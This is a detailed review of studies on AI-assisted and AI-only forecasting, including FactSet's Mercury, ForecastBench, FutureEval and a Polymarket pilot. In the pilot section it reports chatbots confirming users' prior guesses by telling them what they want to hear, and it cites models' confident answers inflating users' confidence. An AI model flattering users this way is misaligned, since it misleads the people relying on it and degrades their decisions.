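Whether people write decimals doesn't depend on the share price, so a different month could have reversed the accuracy result by luck, but not the result about decimals. The number of participants also matters more here, because each person's way of writing a forecast is a separate observation. The discussion group, however, supplies fewer independent observations than it has members, because they influence one another.

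Nobody can reliably forecast a share price to the cent a month ahead. If the decimals in ChatGPT users' forecasts reflected real certainty, the extra confidence was unwarranted whether the price rose or fell. Moore and Healy would call this overprecision. We can't tell from the decimals whether these users overestimated their own skill or expected to beat other people.

Whether a forecast has decimals or is a round number is a weak measure of confidence. ChatGPT readily produces prices with decimals, and a user who copies one, or averages it with a first guess, may be no surer than before. A group may settle on a round number as a convenient compromise. Asking everyone for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the price would have been better. A real rise in confidence is still plausible, because *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that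 seeing a model's answers and stated confidence substantially raised people's own confidence in a laboratory task.

Consulting a model might even reduce overprecision if people asked it for ranges. Chen and colleagues find that the models' ranges are too narrow, but executives' ranges can be much worse. The 2024 version of their paper compares GPT-4 with a survey of chief financial officers, whose 80% ranges for the stock market's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time. GPT-4 was much less miscalibrated. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 was forecasting individual shares and the executives were forecasting the whole market. But managers can clearly be overprecise without a chatbot. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) found overprecision and remarkably poor accuracy in the sales forecasts of more than 6,000 American firms.

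### Tone, trends and the missing colleague

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT encouraged people to assume Nvidia's past rise would continue. ChatGPT had no current market data that might have prompted caution. Its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives, who gave them more weight than their own judgment. Using such a sophisticated tool may also have given them the illusion that they knew everything.

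Their other explanations are about what the ChatGPT users lacked. A person looking at a steep price chart may feel something like a fear of heights, but a chatbot does not. People in a group hear different views and tone down extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive.

The explanation about trends has the most independent support, from Chen and colleagues' work. The experiment itself can't separate the explanations, because the ChatGPT users, unlike the others, had AI advice and nobody to talk to. Adding one group that worked alone without ChatGPT and another that used ChatGPT before meeting would separate the effects of advice and discussion. To test the effect of tone, researchers could give everyone the same forecast, worded cautiously for some and confidently for others.

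Social pressure also doesn't reliably make forecasts more accurate. Fear of looking naive makes people forecast more moderately, but a moderate forecast is only better when the outcome is moderate too. The same pressure could have made the group less accurate if Nvidia had soared again.

### Analysts and the FactSet platform

The study of analysts and FactSet's AI platform avoids the problem of studying a single share. FactSet launched the platform, Mercury, on 14 December 2023. It connects language models to FactSet's databases so that analysts can ask questions in ordinary language, generate charts and assemble presentations. Xue and colleagues examined 39,176 reports that American analysts issued between January 2022 and October 2024. Some reports cover several companies, so the sample contains 46,853 report-company pairs across 2,443 companies.

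They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time. Here one group is reports that cite FactSet as a source, and the other is reports that don't:

effect = (FactSet after − FactSet before) − (others after − others before)

For example, the average number of information sources rose from 19 to 24 in FactSet reports after the launch but stayed roughly flat in other reports, so the estimated effect is about five sources. Subtracting the change in the other reports removes influences common to both groups, such as the general spread of ChatGPT or a year when earnings were hard to predict. Xue and colleagues also adjust for the date, the analyst, and yearly differences between companies and between brokerages.

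The design assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if FactSet had not launched Mercury. Xue and colleagues check this by comparing the contents of the groups' reports quarter by quarter before the launch, and these mostly moved in parallel. But that check does not cover the accuracy of the forecasts.

After the launch, FactSet reports had 23% to 29% more sources of each type, 26% more industry topics and 27% more forecasting methods, relative to the others. They also became 3.3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement, compared with an average of 29%. This gain is not statistically significant in some alternative analyses.

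Xue and colleagues measure accuracy by taking the median error of all analysts who covered the same company in the previous 90 days, subtracting the analyst's own error, and dividing by the standard deviation of all those errors. A higher number means a better forecast. The FactSet reports scored 0.157 lower than the others. The sample average was 0.435, so the drop is a little over a third of an analyst's usual advantage over earlier forecasts. The abstract of a November 2025 draft gives a more dramatic figure, a 59% rise in forecast errors, but the relative measure better accounts for how hard each company was to forecast.

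The estimated loss varies with the method. It is 0.201 when Xue and colleagues reweight the other reports to resemble the FactSet ones. When they adjust for lasting differences between analyst-company pairs, it falls to 0.097 and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Exposure to AI is not use of AI

Xue and colleagues did not observe whether the analysts used Mercury, so, as they acknowledge, their study measures the effect of exposure to FactSet after it added AI. An analyst can cite FactSet for an ordinary table of company accounts, and an analyst who doesn't cite it may have used ChatGPT. If such errors in classifying analysts are random, they make the estimated effect too small.

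The gap between exposure and use could be large. By the end of FactSet's 2024 financial year, its AI preview programme had just over 50 clients, including investors and wealth managers as well as banks. Xue and colleagues found some increase in signs of AI-generated text in FactSet reports after the launch, but the evidence is weak. AI-detection software flagged more of the reports in a small sample, and one of two statistical measures of machine-like prose moved in the expected direction. Neither result was significant at the 5% level.

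Analysts also chose whether to use FactSet. The share of reports citing it rose after the launch, from around 25% in the third quarter of 2023 to about 50% by the end of 2024. Analysts who had just changed data providers might have forecast worse for a while even without AI. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by 0.100 when Xue and colleagues excluded analysts who switched. Reports that cited FactSet's competitors showed no similar decline, which makes a general problem with financial data platforms unlikely.

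### The attention bottleneck

Xue and colleagues argue that the platform made information cheaper to gather but no easier to digest. An analyst who receives twice as much evidence still has to check it, decide what matters and turn it into a single earnings forecast. If this is why accuracy fell, the loss should be greatest among analysts with the least attention to spare. They test this by dividing the sample in three ways:

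| Measure of workload | Change in accuracy, heavier workload | Change in accuracy, lighter workload | One-tailed p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 | 0.029 |
| Team size (smaller means heavier workload) | −0.191 | −0.020 | 0.069 |
| Forecasts for two or more companies that day | −0.205 | −0.066 | 0.092 |

The loss is statistically significant in all three groups with heavier workloads and in none of those with lighter ones. The differences between the groups are less certain. Their p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, leaving none below 0.05. The three comparisons agree, but they aren't independent, because they all divide the same sample.

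Other explanations fit the evidence less well. If Mercury were inventing facts, the evidence in FactSet reports should have become a worse guide to companies' later earnings, but it didn't detectably worsen. The reports didn't become more repetitive or harder to read, so padding seems unlikely. If analysts were using AI to skip their checks, one would expect a greater decline in reports published soon after earnings announcements, but the decline was no greater in those reports.

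Xue and colleagues then trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast earnings from the positive and negative signals in each report, the company's past finances and other analysts' recent forecasts. In these tests, the human analysts' relative accuracy fell by 0.100 after the launch, but the algorithm's did not fall. If the information had become worse, the algorithm's accuracy should have fallen too.

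This is useful evidence for overload, but it has two weaknesses. The algorithm learned from a random selection of company-years, some of them later than the ones it had to predict, so it may have benefited from information about the future, as Xue and colleagues admit. It could also have relied mainly on past finances and other analysts' forecasts, in which case it would have stayed accurate even if the new material in the reports was worthless.

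Conflicting evidence, which Xue and colleagues also propose as a partial explanation, seems to account for very little of the decline. Their measure of conflict among a report's signals rose by 0.016 in FactSet reports after the launch, and each additional unit of conflict is associated with 0.256 lower accuracy. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.004, less than 3% of the total. The true contribution may be larger, because the measure is crude: a language model simply sorted each signal into positive, negative or neutral. But the case for overload depends much more on the comparisons of workload and on the algorithm.

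### Overload is not overconfidence

Overload is different from overconfidence, since an overloaded analyst may know that a forecast is shaky, and one who has read everything carefully may still be too sure. The FactSet study didn't measure confidence, because its data contain single earnings forecasts without ranges or ratings of certainty. It supports the claim that AI can make forecasts less accurate, but doesn't directly support the claim that AI makes forecasters more confident.

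Overload and overconfidence also have different remedies. Overloaded analysts could follow fewer companies, work in larger teams or use software that reconciles conflicting evidence before they see it. These changes may not help people whose main problem is overconfidence, who might learn more from giving ranges and checking how often the outcome falls within them.

Overload may also explain why Italian analysts became less accurate when they lost ChatGPT, while American analysts became less accurate when FactSet added AI. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mainly saved the Italians time on routine tasks, whereas FactSet's Mercury gave the Americans more to read. Neither study tests this directly, but if it is right, the same analyst could forecast better with one AI tool and worse with another.

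## The case that the best AI forecasters no longer need the human

Studies of AI assistants treat a person as the forecaster and the AI as the helper. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the question now is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with web search and a set research procedure, that produces forecasts without human help. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but results since then changed his mind. He has a stake in the matter because he works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters.

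Much of the case rests on speed and cost. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. So AI forecasters only have to do about as well as top humans to replace them, provided that nobody can improve the AI's forecasts. There is now good evidence that the best systems match top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers have hardly tested whether skilled people can still improve those systems' forecasts.

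### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The rest are "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them. On market questions, forecasters see the platform's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due, according to a pseudonymous reanalysis by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*.

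The human side of the comparison is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. The latest models have answered none of the same questions, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it compares each forecaster with the market:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored −0.0220 on a different, later set of questions. Dominus finds that forecasters do best against the market when the market is least certain, so the scores depend partly on how difficult the questions were, and comparing them directly isn't fair. But correcting for the mix of questions barely changes the superforecasters'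 score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41). The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to turn their reasoning into a final probability. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but their p-values of 0.14 to 0.16 are weaker support for parity. The trend line in the Institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had pointed to parity in November 2026, so AI reached it slightly early.

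A p-value of 0.41 means the data don't show whether Cassi or the superforecasters are more accurate, not that the two are equally accurate. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the test puts a single model at a disadvantage, because it is compared with the median of a crowd, which usually beats the individuals in it. This objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which pools several models.

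The market prices are a bigger problem for the claim that AI no longer needs people. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench also runs simpler models of its own, with and without showing them the market price. On an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

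Those prices come largely from people's bets and forecasts. The superforecasters saw them too, so neither side had an unfair advantage. But Cassi matched top humans when it had a crowd's estimate, and its score doesn't show how it would do on questions that no crowd has considered, which organisations often have.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus, people and AI answer the same questions in the same season, so the AI is not compared with old human forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and compares them with ten "Pros" chosen for their forecasting records. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and the price of petrol. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots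 could not see.

Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and then calculates

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 65%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.65) = −8. A score of zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
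|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically assigned 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. The gap fell to 1.2% by spring 2026 and to 0.3% that summer, which is nearly a tie (p = 0.935). The summer figure, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), seems to be the newest comparison of this kind.

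The summer result is no stronger as evidence of equality than the spring one, though, because its interval in the table, calculated from the p-value, is wider and so is compatible with a larger advantage on either side. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The large improvement came earlier, between mid-2025 and early 2026.

Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The teams may have tied anyway because the Pros had already read each other's forecasts, so combining them added little, while the bots had worked separately and gained more from pooling. But pooling only helped among good bots, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

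A person with an ordinary chatbot doesn't have one of these top systems. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news and give a single model a standard prompt, and the best finished 18th out of 173 in the spring. Alexander thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that ForecastBench compares constantly improving AI with a July 2024 snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in, and earlier research found that teams do better than individuals.

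These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, but they apply much less to FutureEval, where the Pros made new forecasts and could confer. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus' statement that Pros had led in every competition "by a large margin". Six weeks later, Metaculus published spring results showing that the margin had almost disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

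Good Judgment's objection to the questions is harder to dismiss. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which there is little data. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which looks easier to answer from existing data. FutureEval's questions are broader but resolve within months. Decisions also often depend on conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

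On some subjects, both people and AI forecast poorly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous math problems, that year. He counts this among several forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Adding a skilled human to the AI would not have helped much if both made the same mistake.

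Good Judgment's main example of human superiority is a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. By its account, the AI relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it. In September 2025, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. The cut happened, but their certainty gained them little, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, against a perfect score of zero for 100%. One correct forecast also can't show that certainty was justified.

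In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. AI working alone should be compared with that combination, but no published data seem to do this. Good Judgment reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it concedes that the sample is small. Even a larger sample of this kind wouldn't show how AI alone compares with superforecasters who use it.

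The Pros in FutureEval may have had help from AI. De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Pros did so, the bots tied with AI-assisted people, and the Pros' score is weak evidence of how well people forecast unaided.

### Why a tie doesn't make people redundant

Suppose a human gives an event a probability h, an AI gives it a, and someone averages the two. The Brier score of the average is

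(average of the two Brier scores) − (h − a)²/4

If the human's forecast is 60% and the AI's is 80%, the last term is 0.01. So if two forecasters have the same Brier score over a set of questions, the average of their forecasts scores better than either one's, unless they agreed on every question. On accuracy alone, an AI's parity with superforecasters is therefore a reason to use both rather than drop the superforecasters.

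How much human forecasters would add depends on how often they disagree with the AI. A similar rule holds for Metaculus' scores. The spread of the spring results implies that averaging the Pro and bot teams' forecasts would have scored at most about 0.4 points above the midpoint between the two teams' scores. That is about the gain from giving 50.2% instead of 50% to something that happens. The summer scores seem to have varied more, which leaves room for a larger gain.

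Paying ten professionals is expensive for an improvement of that size. It might be worth the money for a bank or an intelligence agency with one very important question, but it clearly isn't for a firm that wants a thousand forecasts within days. The practical argument for using AI alone is therefore stronger than the argument that people have nothing to add.

### Picking the ventures that would raise the most money

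On some tasks the AI is so far ahead that a human may have nothing to add. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this with 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still under way, so neither people nor models had access to the results.

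Everyone worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. Each language model made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of the 30 projects in both orders. The researchers also recruited 346 managers through Prolific, had each of them make three comparisons, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on paper while being filmed, without using any technology.

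| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking, and 0 would be no better than chance. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The managers look much better when judged by their top five picks, which raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects. The best investor's top five raised 50% as much. Several models did about as well as the managers on this measure, or slightly better. An investor who wants to find a few big winners might care more about the top five than about the order of the other 25.

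Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, which is worse than the model's 0.74. That fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations on average did worse than the better of the human and the AI. Equal averaging is a crude test, however, because it gives the weaker judge as much say as the stronger one. With better weights, a human can improve on a model if

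human's correlation with outcomes > model's correlation with outcomes × correlation between the two

Adding the investor's ranking to the model's could improve on the model alone only if the two rankings correlated at less than about 0.61 (0.45 divided by 0.74). The combined result of 0.67 implies that they correlated at about 0.58, so even the ideal weights would have barely improved on the model. This calculation is rough, and 30 projects are a small sample, but it suggests that the investor mostly knew things that the model had also picked up from the summary.

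The design made this likely. Investors can normally meet the founders, call people who have worked with them and try the product, but these investors had only the same 500 words as the model. There were also only three of them, and nobody had established that they were unusually good. The experiment shows that current models can beat ordinary managers and some trained investors at judging written summaries, but it is weaker evidence about how models compare with top investors who have their own sources.

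No one in the experiment worked with a model. Csaszar and colleagues combined rankings that people and models had made separately, and they accept that having people work with the models might do better. An investor who read the model's reasoning might have spotted a factual error or a risk it had missed, but might also have abandoned a good ranking.

### The chess analogy

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. If forecasting follows the course that Schoenegger and colleagues describe in chess, people will be able to improve on strong AI's forecasts for about a decade, after which they will have nothing to add.

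Csaszar and colleagues also compare their results with Deep Blue's victory, but they do not claim that AI has reached the same point in business strategy. Unlike chess, strategic forecasting covers many different problems and has no undisputed human champion to beat.

Access to information may matter more. A chess program has all the information about the board that its human partner has, but a forecaster may know something that an AI can't find, such as what a minister said in private or how a factory manager sounded on the phone. People with such knowledge can improve a forecast even if the AI reasons much better than they do. But they may not need to make the forecast themselves, because they could tell the AI what they know and let it work out the probability.

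Forecasting could also skip the period in which human and machine work well together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who count the same information twice because they treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it repeats what they already know. When the human and the AI share much of their information, the model implies that the best arrangement goes straight from the human alone to the AI alone. Chess didn't skip that period, even though both partners saw the same board, probably because people and programs made different kinds of mistakes. FutureEval's data could help determine whether top forecasters and AI still do.

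The chess analogy is also a poor guide to timing. In chess, people can play thousands of games and soon see whether the human partner helps. Forecasts take months to resolve and luck strongly affects the scores, so people could keep correcting AI forecasts for years after their corrections stopped helping. But the bots in FutureEval almost closed a large gap in less than a year, so the period when human partners are useful could be much shorter than a decade, or already over for some kinds of question.

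### The experiment that is missing

No experiment from 2026 seems to have directly tested whether skilled forecasters can beat a top AI forecaster by revising its forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* comes closest, with a small pilot in which most people working with a model either matched it by deferring to it or did worse, while a minority matched or beat a prediction market. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses ForecastBench data from 500 people, but it combines human and AI forecasts by a rule instead of having people revise the AI's.

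Csaszar and colleagues mention two other recent experiments on people who use AI for business decisions. Kanis and colleagues found that using a language model changed how people thought about a problem but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when time was short. Camuffo and colleagues found that the design of the AI tool affected whether people evaluated its advice critically or delegated the decision to it. Both findings are reasons for a trial with superforecasters to test more than one way of presenting the AI's forecast.

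Such a trial would need many questions. In FutureEval's spring season, the difference between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. With that much variation, a true difference of two points would take about 320 questions to reach statistical significance, and a difference of one point nearly 1,300. If people only adjusted the AI's forecasts, their own would stay closer to the AI's, so fewer questions might be enough. FutureEval gives its Pros about 100 questions a season and runs three seasons a year, so it could test for a two-point difference in about a year by showing the bots' forecasts to half the Pros.

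## The case that the benefit depends on the forecaster

An assistant can leave a group's average accuracy almost unchanged while making some members much better forecasters and others much worse. Most trials report averages, which would hide this. The most striking evidence that the benefit depends on the forecaster comes from a small 2026 pilot. People who reasoned through questions with a language model forecast almost as well as a betting market, while people who used a model to check a guess they had already made did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The pilot has serious problems, but larger experiments on other prediction tasks support the milder claim that people gain more from AI if they know how good their own judgment is.

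### Who should gain most

In many other kinds of work, AI helps the least skilled most. *The ABC’s of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of health insurance brokers. AI-based decision support improved retirees' choices by $278 on average and narrowed the gap between better and worse brokers.

Simple arithmetic suggests that forecasting should be similar. Let H be the average squared distance between a person's probabilities and the true chances, and let A be the same figure for the AI. If their errors are unrelated and the person always moves halfway towards the AI's forecast, the person's new figure is (H + A)/4, so

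gain = H − (H + A)/4 = ¾H − ¼A

Suppose A is 0.04. A weak forecaster with an H of 0.12 gains 0.08, while a strong one with an H of 0.01 loses 0.0025. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average gain is about 0.039, which doesn't show that the strong forecasters got worse.

But not everyone moves halfway toward a model's forecast. A weak forecaster may not notice when the forecast is based on a misinterpretation of the question or leaves out recent news, and so may follow bad advice as readily as good. A strong forecaster may catch the mistake and use the rest of the advice, but has less error to remove. The trial of 991 people found no difference in benefit between weaker and stronger forecasters, but its measure of skill was too poor to show whether there is one.

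### The Polymarket pilot

The neuroscientist Vivienne Ming describes her pilot in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. She recruited 108 adults by flyer in Berkeley, California, and paid them $20 for each of three sessions. In the main study, 78 people, 42 of them students, worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other 14 each had one language model, either a small open one (Llama 3.1 or Qwen3) or a larger one (GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro).

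The 30 questions were live Polymarket contracts on economics, international relations and business, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team got ten at random. Teammates worked together but entered their own probabilities. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

Afterwards, she sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer and did little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" reasoned with the model step by step, considering what might disrupt the expected outcome and using the model to stay close to the data.

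| Forecaster | Number of people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 | – |
| Polymarket | – | 3.5 | – |

Together, the 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 averaged by people without it. The figures in the table give an approximate 95% interval for the difference, from 3 points worse with AI to 5 points better. If Ming had reported only this comparison, the AI would have seemed to make little difference.

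Forecasters can only get a score like the Validators' by making some confident mistakes. For example, someone who was 90% sure of every answer but right only 62% of the time would score about 31. Ming's explanation, in a newspaper essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, is that Validators asked the model for evidence to support their guesses, and chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

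The Automators' score is harder to explain. The paper's opening describes them as matching the model, but 10.4 is much worse than 5.5. Even Llama, the weakest model, scored 7.1 alone, so the Automators can hardly have copied the answers the models gave on their own. They may have asked worse questions than Ming did, or moved only part of the way towards the model's answer.

### A model that refused to answer

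The remaining 30 people worked with a small open model that Ming had retuned to withhold answers and prompt people to reason instead. She classed 30% of them as Cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study, a difference that chance could easily explain. These Cyborgs scored 4.2. The people she considered would-be Automators scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Users rated their satisfaction with the model at 1 or 2 out of 10.

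If the would-be Automators resembled the Automators in the main study, most of the Automators' benefit came from seeing the model's answers. That counts against the suggestion by Schoenegger and colleagues that conversation accounted for much of the improvement in their trial. For the Cyborgs, conversation seems to have been enough. But it is surprising that they got so close to the market's accuracy with a weak model that wouldn't give them a forecast, so they may have had another source of information.

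### Which traits went with accuracy

In the first session, participants took reasoning tests and filled in personality questionnaires. Among people with AI, those who scored higher on perspective-taking, the tendency to see things from other people's point of view, had lower error (r = −0.32, p = 0.04). Curiosity (−0.26) and intellectual humility (−0.25) were also correlated with lower error, but not significantly. General cognitive ability and fluid reasoning had almost no correlation with error. Among people without AI, all five traits predicted lower error, with correlations of −0.66 for humility and about −0.45 for the others.

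Ming concludes that AI makes raw ability matter less and that collaborative traits determine who does better than the model. These correlations are poor evidence for that, because a correlation measures how closely scores follow a trait, not how many points the trait is worth. The intervals in the table imply that scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points with AI and 0.9 without. People one standard deviation higher in general ability therefore had, on average, about 0.4 points less error without AI and 1.2 points less with it. The second figure is very uncertain, but it gives no reason to think that ability stopped mattering.

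The nine Validators also account for about four fifths of the variation in scores among people with AI, so the correlations mostly reflect how those nine differed from everyone else. Perspective-taking was one of at least five traits that Ming tested, so a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Cyborgs scored 3.2 to 4.1 standard deviations higher than other AI users on humility, curiosity and perspective-taking. Groups that far apart hardly overlap, which is rare for questionnaire scores. The paper doesn't report whether the person who sorted participants into styles knew their trait scores or their accuracy. Knowing either could have influenced the sorting.

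Press accounts go further than the paper. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI's cyborg problem*, Ming estimates that 5% to 10% of the general population are Cyborgs, and it barely mattered whether they used an advanced model or a cheap one. In the pilot, 9 of the 42 people with AI (21%) were Cyborgs, but nobody can estimate the share in the population from 42 volunteers in one city. Despite its title, the paper also doesn't compare its AI users' accuracy by model. With 14 teams spread over four models, each model would have had only three or four teams.

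### How far to trust the pilot

Nobody assigned people to styles, so the Cyborgs might have forecast well and the Validators badly whatever tool they had. Ming didn't test the same people without AI first, which would have helped to rule this out. The scores of the group without AI are some evidence against this, because they cluster so tightly around 14.7 that hardly anyone in that group can have scored near 3.8 or 31.7. If those scores are right, and the groups were similar to begin with, the AI must have made a large difference to some people.

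But the scores are suspiciously close together. Each person answered only ten questions, so luck alone should have spread their averages widely. When Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested forecasting prompts, scores on single questions varied enough to spread ten-question averages by roughly 4 points on Ming's scale, compared with 0.9 among her unaided forecasters. She acknowledges that the variation was low but doesn't explain it. She also excluded one person with a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible because an average of squares can't be negative. The data or the calculation was wrong for at least that person, and other researchers would need to check the individual forecasts before relying on the remaining scores.

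Teammates discussed the same ten questions, so their scores aren't independent either. Nine Cyborgs could have come from three teams. The intervals and p-values treat every person as a separate observation, so in that case they make the results look far more certain than they are.

The comparison with the market is also weaker than the paper suggests. It describes the Cyborgs as matching or exceeding Polymarket's accuracy. "Matching" is reasonable given the uncertainty, but the Cyborgs' score of 3.8 was slightly worse than Polymarket's 3.5. Polymarket's prices are also public, and the paper doesn't say whether participants could look them up. Anyone who did could have scored about 3.5 without the model's help. Ming plans to fix the time of each forecast relative to the market in a replication, which would make the comparison fairer. The pilot is at best suggestive evidence that people with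 AI can beat AI alone, because the Cyborgs' lead over the four models' average was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also calls the pilot preliminary and recommends testing different ways of working with AI instead of assuming that one of them always determines success. Ming's replication would assign people to styles where feasible. Her explanation of the Validators could be tested sooner by an experiment described in Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization*. In it, 1,000 Americans told an AI interviewer their views on Donald Trump's policies and then predicted whether his approval ratings would rise or fall. Researchers randomly gave them no assistant, an assistant that could see the interview or one that could not. No results seem to have appeared yet, but Ming's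 explanation would look much stronger if the assistant that could see the interview made people surer of their existing beliefs without making them more accurate.

### Knowing how good you are

The evidence from other prediction tasks is better, and it points to a different trait. Caplin and colleagues had 732 people look at 160 photographs and judge the probability that the person in each was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's probability for half of the photographs, and told them that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

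AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. As in other work, less able people gained more. But among people of equal ability, those who were better calibrated gained more, meaning those whose average confidence was closer to the share of photographs they got right. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

When people worked alone, one standard deviation more ability went with 4.0 points more accuracy, while better calibration, meaning a more accurate sense of their own ability, made almost no difference. With the AI, the gain was 1.8 points for ability and 1.5 for calibration. Calibration probably mattered more with the AI because people had to decide when to follow it. Overconfident people tended to lose accuracy when the AI was right, and underconfident people when it was wrong.

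The less able participants had the most to gain from AI help, but they also tended to misjudge themselves more. Four in five participants were overconfident when working alone. Caplin and colleagues calculate that AI help shrank the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%, and would have shrunk it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. Even with AI help, 68% of participants did worse than they would have by copying the AI every time.

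Professionals show a similar but weaker pattern. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Their accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. A radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.7 points less, and one who was better calibrated by the same amount gained 0.5 points more. Martin measured each radiologist's skill on other patients' X-rays. Measuring skill and improvement from the same answers would make people who were unlucky the first time look weak and then seem to improve.

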